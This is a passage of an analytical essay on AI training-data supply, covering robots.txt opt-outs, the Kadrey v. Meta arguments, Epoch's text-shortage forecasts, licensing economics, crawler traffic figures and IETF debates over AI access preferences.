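The Swiss team that built Apertus, a family of open models, applied the same rule in a much larger training run. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team took the million English domains and the million non-English domains with the most text, checked their robots.txt files in January 2025, and removed the opted-out sites from every crawl back to 2013. They kept sites whose robots.txt files were unavailable.

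The English collection fell from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens. The collection in other languages fell from 47 to 45 trillion, or about 4%, and most of that loss was in widely used European languages.

A company that obeyed only the rules for its own crawler would lose less than these figures. Of the English text the team removed, 83% came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, 42% from sites that blocked Anthropic's and 17% from sites that blocked Meta's.

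The table compares the Apertus models with others before any fine-tuning. The first score averages six tests of general language understanding, and the second is for MMLU, the test of academic subjects.

| Model | Language understanding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
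| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model nearly matches the Llama model of its size on both language and MMLU. The larger one matches Llama on language but scores almost 11 points lower on MMLU. We would expect this if large models learn more from the opted-out sites and so lose more without them.

Other explanations are more likely, however. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set the larger model's learning rate too low. They also used about 40% non-English text and a training method that skips 2% of tokens to reduce memorisation. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B differ by 8.5 points on MMLU, which suggests how much such choices can matter. Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs and still train a competent model of this size, but comparisons with other developers' models can't isolate the effect of doing so.

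### Using only openly licensed text

Some developers go further and use only text they have clear permission to copy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and two models called Comma. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7 over 11 tests, and the one trained on 2 trillion averaged 57.4. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that both outperform baseline models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. In a smaller comparison, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, the new dataset also gave better results than the Pile, which includes unlicensed text, and nearly matched OSCAR, which is drawn from Common Crawl.

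These results show that carefully chosen sources can replace an ordinary web crawl in a run of one or two trillion tokens, but not that they can do so in much longer runs. At about four bytes per token, the 8-terabyte collection holds around 2 trillion tokens before filtering, so a 15-trillion-token run would have to go through it seven or eight times.

Replacing text from publishers may be harder in languages with less text online. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their material. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a first attempt to measure what such material adds to Norwegian models. The English results may not hold for Norwegian, because English has many more sites that might repeat what a publisher has reported.

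### What one book is worth

The same question came up in Kadrey v. Meta, where thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta's side estimated that a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which it called no different from noise.

That is plausible, but we can infer very little from it about books as a group. If a million books together raise a score by five points, the average book adds 0.000005 points, which no benchmark could detect. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is around 0.4 points, and even an effect of 0.06 points would be far too small to measure. The benchmarks also contain no questions about the plots of particular novels, where a single book would make the most difference.

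The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls books as a group, by contrast, "especially valuable" for training, because they are well written and stay consistent over long stretches of text. It quotes a Meta employee who called books the "best resources we can think of" and notes that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

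The authors' lawyers also played down the benefit to Meta. In *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), they pointed out that Meta had trained models without LibGen, a library of pirated books, and argued that the piracy made its models only "marginally better" than some competitors'. Both sides had a reason to give a low estimate, since it helped Meta if each book was worth almost nothing and the authors if Meta could have managed without the pirated copies. Neither argument replaces a controlled experiment that removes all the books.

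### If opt-outs spread

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion unique tokens, then sites holding some share of them opt out and the developer removes their old pages too. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla coefficients to estimate how much the loss would rise if the developer trained on the remaining text once, and if it repeated that text until the run reached 15 trillion tokens. The last two columns show the share of facts that would disappear entirely if each site decided independently.

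| Text removed | Rise in loss, one pass (nats) | Rise in loss, with repetition (nats) | Facts lost if on one site | Facts lost if on five sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.001 | under 0.0001 | 8% | 0.0003% |
| 25% | 0.003 | under 0.0001 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.042 | 0.003 | 90% | 59% |

The third column uses the 2023 formula for repeated text, which ignores overfitting, so its last figure is probably too low. Even so, scarcity alone would do little harm at today's level of opt-outs. The average loss would rise only slightly if half the text disappeared.

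Facts follow a different pattern. At first, a model loses almost none of the facts that appear on several sites, which fits the result for news. As more sites opt out, the copies disappear along with the originals, and the losses speed up. A model loses a fact that appears on only one site as soon as that site opts out. The experiments so far have all been in the first row of the table, so a small effect there doesn't imply a small effect in the rows below.

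The table also doesn't account for differences between the sites that opt out and the rest of the web. An opt-out by a few medical publishers probably harms a model more than a change in one shop platform's default, which can remove thousands of sites but hardly affect what the model knows. Reputable news sites are over six times as likely as misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. If that gap persists, each new crawl will collect a less reliable selection of recent news, even if the total amount of text barely falls.

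## Have forecasts of a text shortage held up?

The best-known early forecast of a text shortage was wrong, and it is too soon to judge the one that replaced it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Its researchers then raised their estimate of the supply to about 300 trillion tokens, and *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) forecast that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The largest training sets that developers have disclosed since are about an eighth of the estimated supply.

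### Where the 300 trillion tokens come from

A developer could in principle collect the 300 trillion tokens, but nobody is known to hold them all. The full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024), uses Google's index as a stand-in for the reachable web and estimates that the index contains about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's own median, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

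They then judged from published filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making models much worse. They also assumed that training on this text repeatedly would be worth two to five times as much as training on it once. With middle values of 20% and three, the result is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion, of which only about 100 trillion is unique text. The 90% interval for the total runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

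Part of this can be checked against datasets that developers have built. The paper estimates that Common Crawl has 130 trillion tokens. If 20% of those are usable and 40% of the usable tokens are in English, that leaves 26 trillion usable tokens, about 10 trillion of them in English. The Olmo 3 team got 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned English web text, so the estimate is about right for English. But Common Crawl accounts for only a quarter of the 510 trillion, and the other three quarters can't be checked against public datasets in this way.

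### When demand would catch up

To project demand for text, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training set sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest were typically around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the largest would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028.

They also made a second projection, from computing power. If a developer uses *r* tokens per parameter, the usual estimate of *C* = 6*ND* training operations gives

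$$D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

They set *r* to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Averaging the two projections gave a median date of 2028, when the largest training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

The projected date of the shortage depends little on the supply of text. The researchers assumed that the stock of web text grows by at most 10% a year while demand more than doubles, so finding twice as much text would delay the shortage by only nine or ten months. They also considered including private messages and closed social networks, which would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

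The number of tokens per parameter matters more, and many developers use well over 20. For the same computing power, raising this ratio fivefold requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text and brings the forecast date forward to 2027. Raising it a hundredfold requires ten times as much text and brings the date forward to 2025.

Running out in this sense wouldn't stop progress. Developers could still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. After that, they expected developers to get around the shortage with generated text and more efficient training. Press coverage was gloomier. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that AI systems "could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". In May 2026, Epoch's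 page about the forecast still had the June 2024 figures.

### Why the first forecast failed

The 2022 forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Epoch later summarised the forecast as predicting that this text would run out by 2024, although The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* gave the date as "as soon as 2026".

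This forecast was about right on demand but too low on supply. In 2024, Databricks reported training its DBRX model on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which led Epoch to multiply its estimate of high-quality text by five. The experiments on repetition raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

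The estimate of usable text rose about thirtyfold in two years because researchers changed their minds about which text was usable, and hardly at all because people had written more. When the amount of text used for training grows 2.4 times a year, a stock thirty times as large lasts about four years longer, which accounts for the whole shift in the forecast shortage from 2024 to 2028. The estimate could easily rise or fall again. It would rise, for example, if large models turned out to need less filtering.

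A reply to a reader under *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described a "soft consensus" among Epoch's staff that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than computing power, though this was based more on intuition than on rigorous research.

### The "peak data" debate

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text doesn't, because there is only one internet. He predicted that pretraining as developers then practised it would end.

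Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* says that an edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reported growing concern about peak data and projections that data would run out between 2026 and 2032. Those are Epoch's dates, so the projections probably repeat Epoch's forecast rather than independently support it.

Sutskever was right that the supply of text grows far more slowly than computing power, but his claim is wrong if taken literally, since every crawl still brings in many pages that earlier ones didn't have. It was unclear whether the slower growth in text would hold models back.

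For a while, the forecasts seemed to have held up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the losses differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score.

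In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as support for the claim in the title.

I don't think either half of that curve tells us much about text, however.

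A forum post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. If so, a shortage of text didn't cause the flat stretch, and the later drop doesn't show that a shortage ended. The losses also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, which is a poor test of what web text contributes.

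### What developers have disclosed

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. At Epoch's growth rate, the largest training sets would reach 36 trillion tokens a year later. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, also from 2025, though that included images and video. The largest disclosed training sets kept up with the trend for at least a year.

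Many other developers used far fewer tokens. The Swiss Apertus team used 15 trillion in 2025, and the Olmo 3 mixture contains about 6 trillion. These totals can also include repeated passes over the same text and machine-written text, so a run of 36 trillion tokens may need much less human-written text than that.

For 2026, the trend predicts 58 trillion tokens if it starts from Epoch's figure of 10 trillion, or 86 trillion if it starts from Llama 3. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites a steeper estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, that training sets double every eight months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold in two years, reaching 120 trillion tokens if we start from Llama 3. None of the disclosed totals above is close to 120 trillion, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs, so we have to estimate them from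 computing power.

### How much text a 2026 model needs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's disclosure. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The fullest account of this passage is a Chinese article by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of each operation, has accounted for most recent gains. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

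The table uses the formula above to convert these operation counts into the tokens needed, in trillions, for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The middle row uses a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Training operations | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 per parameter | 2,000 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
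| 10²⁶ (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 18 | 41 | 183 |
| 10²⁷ (roughly GPT-6 Astra) | 58 | 129 | 577 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ (Epoch's projection for 2028) | 408 | 913 | 4,082 |

A model at Anthropic's ceiling needs about 6% of Epoch's estimated 300 trillion tokens of text if it is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about 14% if it is trained on 100. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-6 Astra would need 58 trillion tokens, which happens to match Epoch's trend for 2026.

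The last column reflects a claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. If that were typical, the largest runs would already need more text than Epoch thinks exists. The figure is probably an upper limit. Llama 3 8B comes close to it, but Villalobos and colleagues note that the largest models usually have lower ratios because training them at such high ratios costs so much.

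Many current models are sparse, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. The *N* in the formula then counts only the active parameters, and the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that the best ratio is 60 or 120 for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. Training such a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take 32 or 45 trillion tokens. Nesov also points out that a claim about "most" Claude models allows for the largest ones to have used more.

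Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reduce the need for text. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes training after pretraining. If only a quarter of the operations went to pretraining, the text needed would halve, from 18 to 9 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. This later training can also improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5.

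Text can still matter if Kaplan is right, because better methods include better ways of choosing it. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and open training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train on about 6 billion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, and even the 2019 dataset had 9 billion. The gain from newer data therefore came mainly from better text rather than longer runs on more of it, although larger crawls gave the filters more to choose from. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

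### What would show that text is the limit

Whether a developer is short of text depends on the operations it spends on pretraining, its preferred number of tokens per parameter, the unique text it holds, and how far it can stretch that text by repeating or rewriting it. If stretching makes *U* unique tokens worth *mU*, the text runs short when

$$C > \frac{6\,(mU)^2}{r}$$

If a developer has 15 trillion unique tokens and can train on them four times with little loss, *m* is about four. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would run short of text at about 10²⁷ operations, roughly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At 100 tokens per parameter, it would run short at about 2 × 10²⁶. A developer could therefore reach its own limit long before anyone uses 300 trillion tokens. The limit grows with the square of *m*, so doubling the value of each unique token through better training would allow four times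 as many operations.

The strongest evidence of a shortage would be a large training run that improved much more when the developer added unique text than when it spent the same money on computing power or better methods. Nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of current frontier models. A weaker sign would be that loss stopped falling even as the developer used more computing power per pretraining run, provided it had also tried repeating and rewriting the text it had. OpenAI's flat years don't show this if the company wasn't scaling up its pretraining.

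Developers' choices could also reveal a shortage. A developer without enough text might have to train a larger model when it would prefer a small, cheap one, or make ten or twenty passes over its data where it used to make two. Benchmark scores are less useful because they can rise even when pretraining isn't improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

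Spending also gives a clue to whether text is running short. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected the reverse if data became the bottleneck. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The $100 million that Meta once discussed paying for book licences is about 1% of that. Low spending is only weak evidence that text is abundant, because developers may be paying little simply because they can crawl it for free. But if they began paying billions for text they couldn't crawl, that would be a strong sign of a shortage.

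## Do developers need to crawl broadly?

A developer starting from nothing needs trillions of tokens, and the web is the only cheap source of that much text. That doesn't mean a developer with a large archive needs another broad crawl, or that anyone needs a particular site. AI companies have made a good case to governments and courts that models need a great deal of varied text, but they have offered much less evidence that they need to keep collecting it.

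### The companies' case

OpenAI made the best-known statement on this question in December 2023, to a House of Lords committee studying language models. Its *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) called it "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model trained only on century-old books wouldn't meet people's needs. This argument is about copyright rather than crawling, since a developer can use copyrighted text with permission, and OpenAI listed licensed text among its sources.

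OpenAI (2025) argued for broad access more directly, telling the White House that more data "from the widest possible range of sources" leads to more powerful systems. It warned that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones lost the protection of fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

Google made a similar case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January 2026 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Roxanne Carter, who works on Google's copyright policy, said a model needs "as much data as you possibly can" give it. For example, a model trained only on the phrase "peanut butter" would never learn about peanut allergies. Carter said models also need bad text, because they can't recognise spam without having seen any.

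Together, these statements make a reasonable argument. Models learn from variety, and nobody can tell in advance which pages will matter. Asking permission for each page is impractical. One site's refusal does little harm, but a law that made refusal easy could remove most of the web from training data. The earlier estimates of lost facts support that last point, because they show losses growing faster as more sites leave.

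But the peanut example is about variety, and another similar crawl mostly adds more of the same mixture. None of these statements includes a measurement of what a new crawl adds to an archive.

### The critics' case

The Lords committee wasn't persuaded, and in its March 2026 report it urged the government to reject a broad copyright exception for commercial AI training, require developers to disclose more about their data and help a licensing market develop (PPC Land, *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*, 2026). The government had originally preferred an exception with an opt-out, but abandoned that preference later the same month (Squire Patton Boggs, *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence*, 2026). The trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with the committee and said that clearer rules to encourage text and data mining would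 attract investment.

One committee member suggested that Britain build an open model from copyright-cleared British material, and pointed to Olmo 3, which had reportedly cost only $90 million. Guy Gadney, who runs a small AI studio, agreed that this figure disproved claims that new language models are prohibitively expensive. But most of Olmo 3's training text came from web pages, so its cost doesn't show that a developer can manage without a crawl.

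The Comma models, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, are better evidence, though only for fairly short training runs. They don't contradict OpenAI's statement about copyrighted material, because most openly licensed text is still under copyright.

In Kadrey v. Meta, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that models improve with more good text, but called it "ridiculous" to suggest that copyright rulings would stop the technology. The judge wrote that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, "they will figure out a way to compensate ...".

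### Needing text, needing more and needing a site

There is good evidence that leading models need web-scale text. Nobody has trained one without a broad crawl, and the openly licensed collections are too small to replace it. It is still unclear whether a future developer could replace a broad crawl by combining those collections with licensed archives and enough rewritten text.

The claim that a developer who already has an archive needs more text is much weaker. Such a developer does need new text to cover recent events and languages with few pages online, and may need it if they have far more computing power than text. But training on the existing collection a few times reduces average loss almost as much as training on new text.

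A developer usually doesn't need any particular site. Meta's side made the same point about single books in the Kadrey case, but Meta (2025) also argued there that nobody could license all the text in the "massive web crawls" that supply most training data. These arguments are compatible, because a single text can be worthless for training even if the whole collection is indispensable.

### Why small contributions add up to a large one

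Suppose a developer's 15 trillion unique tokens come from 10,000 sites of equal size, and it trains on them for 60 trillion tokens, or four passes. If some sites leave, it repeats the rest more often. The 2023 formula for repeated text then gives:

| Sites removed | Fall in effective data | Fall per site removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012% | 0.0012% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.0012% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.0013% |
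| 5,000 | 11% | 0.0022% |
| 9,000 | 59% | 0.0066% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.0100% |

When the first of the 10,000 sites leaves, the developer loses almost no effective data, because the other 9,999 can fill in. Measuring each site's contribution this way and adding up the results would account for only 12% of the effective data. The other 88% can't be attributed to any single site and is lost only as many sites leave together. Each of the last thousand sites to leave takes away about 35 times as much effective data as the first.

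This happens whenever sites can substitute for one another. With *V*(*S*) for the value of a set of sites *S*, and *S* − *i* for the set without site *i*, diminishing returns imply that

$$\sum_i \bigl[V(S)-V(S-i)\bigr] \le V(S)$$

The example treats all text as average, so the table understates the loss of a site with facts found nowhere else. Overfitting, which the formula leaves out, also makes every site somewhat more valuable.

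### What a site could charge

These percentages imply rough prices, because 1% more effective data improves a model about as much as 1% more computing power when the developer has balanced model size and the amount of text well. If the run above costs $1 billion, one of the 10,000 sites is worth about $12,000 to the developer. Each site has 1.5 billion tokens, so a 1,000-token article is worth a little under one cent.

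A site negotiating alone can't expect much more than that for average text, because the developer can walk away. If all the sites negotiated together, they could ask for far more, because the developer would have nothing to train on without them. A standard way to divide joint gains is the Shapley value, which averages a site's contribution over every order in which the sites might join. It would give each site 0.01% of the total, more than eight times what a site adds when it joins last. This gives publishers good reason to form coalitions and developers good reason to negotiate with them one at a time.

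Most sites are too small to be worth negotiating with. If the same archive were spread evenly over the 33.6 million domains in one Common Crawl snapshot, each domain would have about 450,000 tokens. Those tokens would be worth roughly $3.50 in this run, less than a lawyer would charge to start negotiating. Meta's brief calls this market failure, and the argument is convincing for ordinary websites, but less so for large publishers or automatic payments. *AI is eating your journalism* (Kunova, 2026) describes licensing marketplaces, publisher coalitions and tools that charge crawlers for access, all of which could make small payments practical.

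The actual price of a licence also depends on whether the developer can get the text for free, so it reflects the law and the publisher's ability to block crawlers as much as the value of the text. When Meta tried to license books, publishers often didn't hold the necessary rights, and only one offered a price. Meta gave up after finding that a pirate library contained most of the books it had been negotiating for. The court later ruled that the authors had no legal right to a market for training licences, though it expected other plaintiffs to win on different grounds.

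Carter said Google won't pay to train on pages that are freely available on the open web, but does pay for archives, specialised datasets and other content it can't otherwise reach. Some publishers are trying to move their pages into that second group. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block all AI crawlers except those they have approved.

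Licensing deals increasingly leave out training, according to a tracker of 99 deals described in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). That makes sense if a current article is more valuable as a source for a chatbot's answers than as training data, where it would appear once among trillions of tokens.

### Three developers

**A frontier laboratory with an archive** mainly lacks recent text. In Apple's experiments, a small sample of each new crawl was enough to keep a model current, so this need doesn't justify keeping billions of pages a month for training. The laboratory also has the most computing power, which makes new text more useful to it than to anyone else, but it can also afford alternatives such as rewriting existing text, buying licences and running specialised crawls. If it runs a search service, it needs a broad and current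 index anyway.

**A new entrant** can start with Common Crawl's archive or a cleaned version such as FineWeb, which has 20 trillion tokens. With a computing budget of 10²⁴ operations, it would train on about 1.8 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, or 5.8 trillion at ten times that ratio, so it would use up this budget long before it ran out of text.

Even so, access rules could hurt this developer most. OpenAI argued in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that opt-outs and compulsory licensing would leave only the richest firms with enough data, because they own large collections and can pay for more. OpenAI, which described itself there as a "medium-sized" challenger, had an obvious interest in free access, but the concern is reasonable. A list of approved crawlers favours companies that already have deals. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to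 Preserve Fair Use*, by Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), who work for two organisations that promote open access to knowledge, also objects to exclusive agreements that keep data from others. A new entrant doesn't need its own broad crawler, but it does need the public archive to survive and stay reasonably current.

**Developers building a model for a small language** need new text the most, but they benefit least from a general crawl. At the rate of the August 2026 Common Crawl, a crawler would fetch roughly 22,000 pages for every one in Amharic. Asking speakers for website addresses, crawling the sites they name and scanning printed material should all work better.

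Individual sites also matter much more here. A newspaper with 20,000 articles could add the equivalent of a fifth of all the Amharic pages that crawl found. Its publisher would have bargaining power, but the developer might have very little money, so an agreement that gives the publisher something other than cash, such as a digitised archive, may suit both sides better.

### When a wider crawl is worth it

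A developer can decide by putting a price on the improvement it expects and subtracting all the costs:

$$\text{net value} = w\,\Delta Q - \left(F + P + pH + S\right)$$

Δ*Q* is the improvement over the best model the developer could train without the new crawl, measured on a test of whatever it wants to improve, and *w* is the value to the developer of each unit of improvement. *F* is the cost of fetching and storing pages, and *P* is the cost of filtering them. *p* is the probability of a legal claim that would cost *H*, and *S* is the cost to the websites. The developer should crawl more widely if the net value is positive and higher than that of the alternatives.

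| Option | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider crawl | Some of everything, mostly similar to existing text | Fetching, legal risk, load on websites |
| Repetition | More learning from existing text | Computing power, overfitting |
| Rephrasing | Easier learning from existing text | Running the rewriter, added errors |
| Targeted crawl | Chosen subjects, languages or dates | Finding the right pages |
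| Licence | Text that crawlers can't reach | Price and negotiation |

For the laboratory with 15 trillion tokens and a $1 billion training run, a year of monthly crawls might add about 370 billion new tokens, if each crawl yields 100 billion after filtering and 31% of those are new. By the same calculation as before, the resulting reduction in average loss is worth about $3 million. The crawler would have fetched about 26 billion pages, so each fetch is worth about a hundredth of a cent.

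A page is worth very little, but fetching it can cost even less. Pages in the June 2026 crawl averaged 43 kilobytes compressed. At five cents per gigabyte, transferring one costs about a fiftieth of what it is worth. Legal risk could easily change the result, since a one-in-300 chance of a billion-dollar claim would cancel the whole gain.

The answer also depends on how the developer tests the model. If the model needs to know about this year's events, repeating older data won't help, and the developer needs to crawl some new pages. A targeted crawl might be enough, with fewer downloads than a broad one. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, choosing pages by quality score roughly halved the number needed.

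Websites bear most of *S*, and developers can ignore it unless the sites block or charge them. A crawl can therefore be profitable for the developer but wasteful overall. This is especially likely when a site generates each page from a database, which costs far more than the bandwidth to send it.

### Why crawlers are still so active

Low cost explains part of this activity, but much of it isn't for training at all. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, sorts requests from AI crawlers by purpose. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compiled its figures for whole quarters:

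| Purpose | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Mixed | 55.6% | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| User requests | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Search crawlers build an index, and user-request crawlers fetch pages to answer a chatbot user's question. Both need current pages, however much text the company has stored. Among requests with a single declared purpose, training's share fell from 93% to 80% over the year. Its share of all requests rose, mainly because the mixed-purpose category shrank.

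That still leaves a lot of crawling for training. Several companies crawl the same sites separately, so one may be collecting a page for the first time when another already has it. Pages also disappear, and a developer that expects stricter rules may want to copy pages while it can. Many requests are probably repeat visits to pages the company already has. The figures count fetches, so they don't show how much new text the crawlers found or whether anyone trained on it.

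Google's main crawler collects pages for both search and training. In 2025 it made 4.5% of the requests for web pages that Cloudflare saw, compared with 4.2% for all other AI crawlers combined, according to Search Engine Land's *Googlebot dominates web crawling in 2025 as AI bots surge*. Google would have to fetch most of those pages for search anyway, so even a tiny training benefit is worth having.

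Cloudflare sells tools that block crawlers or charge them for access, so it benefits when website owners worry about crawlers. Its categories also depend partly on what crawler operators disclose, and published versions of its figures conflict. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, puts search crawling at 7.5% of requests in April 2026 and 9.3% in May. If total traffic was equal each month, the average for the quarter would be at least 5.6% even with no search crawling in June, but TechnologyChecker reports 4.1%. These problems make small quarterly changes unreliable, but the growth in search crawling over the year is large enough to believe.

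Website owners object to crawling partly because it brings them so few visitors. TechnologyChecker's *Search engine market share* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's crawlers fetched 988 pages for each visitor its services sent to a website. The figure was 309 for OpenAI and 4.9 for Google. These ratios can change sharply between quarters. Anthropic's had been 5,143 a quarter earlier, while Perplexity's rose from 153 to 1,083.

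### The dispute over access rules

Sites have no standard way to tell every company that they accept search crawlers but not training crawlers. Google's own control, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse AI training and stay in search results. Carter conceded that AI features within search are a separate matter, which Google was still discussing with the UK competition regulator.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group trying to agree on a common vocabulary for these preferences, but its members disagree about what the categories should be. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes an October 2025 meeting in Zürich where they discussed defining preferences by what a system produces instead of what goes into it. A month later, the group was "back to square one" after failing to agree on an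 earlier draft, according to the IETF AI Preferences Working Group's *Session Summary* (2025).

Search is one of the main points of dispute. Notes from March 2026 by the IETF AI Preferences Working Group record a concern that search engines could require sites to accept AI training before listing them. Few sites could realistically refuse. Members also disagree about AI answers that use a page fetched when the question is asked. At another meeting that month, one participant called this "the central issue", according to the group's minutes.

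This distinction matters more to many publishers than the rules on training. One newspaper's refusal to allow training barely affects a model, but a chatbot answering a question about that newspaper's investigation may need the article itself. A single setting for "AI" would force the publisher to allow both uses or neither.

Others worry that the standard will restrict too much. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, Tori Noble argued that journalists, researchers and archives also depend on automated access, and that some companies are trying to write their business models into internet standards. Noble acknowledged that AI crawlers can slow sites down or knock them offline.

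By August 2026, the group had removed the most disputed terms but still had no agreement. Its draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), carries a warning that its contents "do not reflect consensus". Even a finished standard would only let sites state their wishes, because the group's charter excludes technical enforcement, checks on crawlers' identity and audits of training data (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). Publishers are looking for enforcement elsewhere. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that British news organisations want a law against crawlers that disguise themselves, following a similar proposal in New York.
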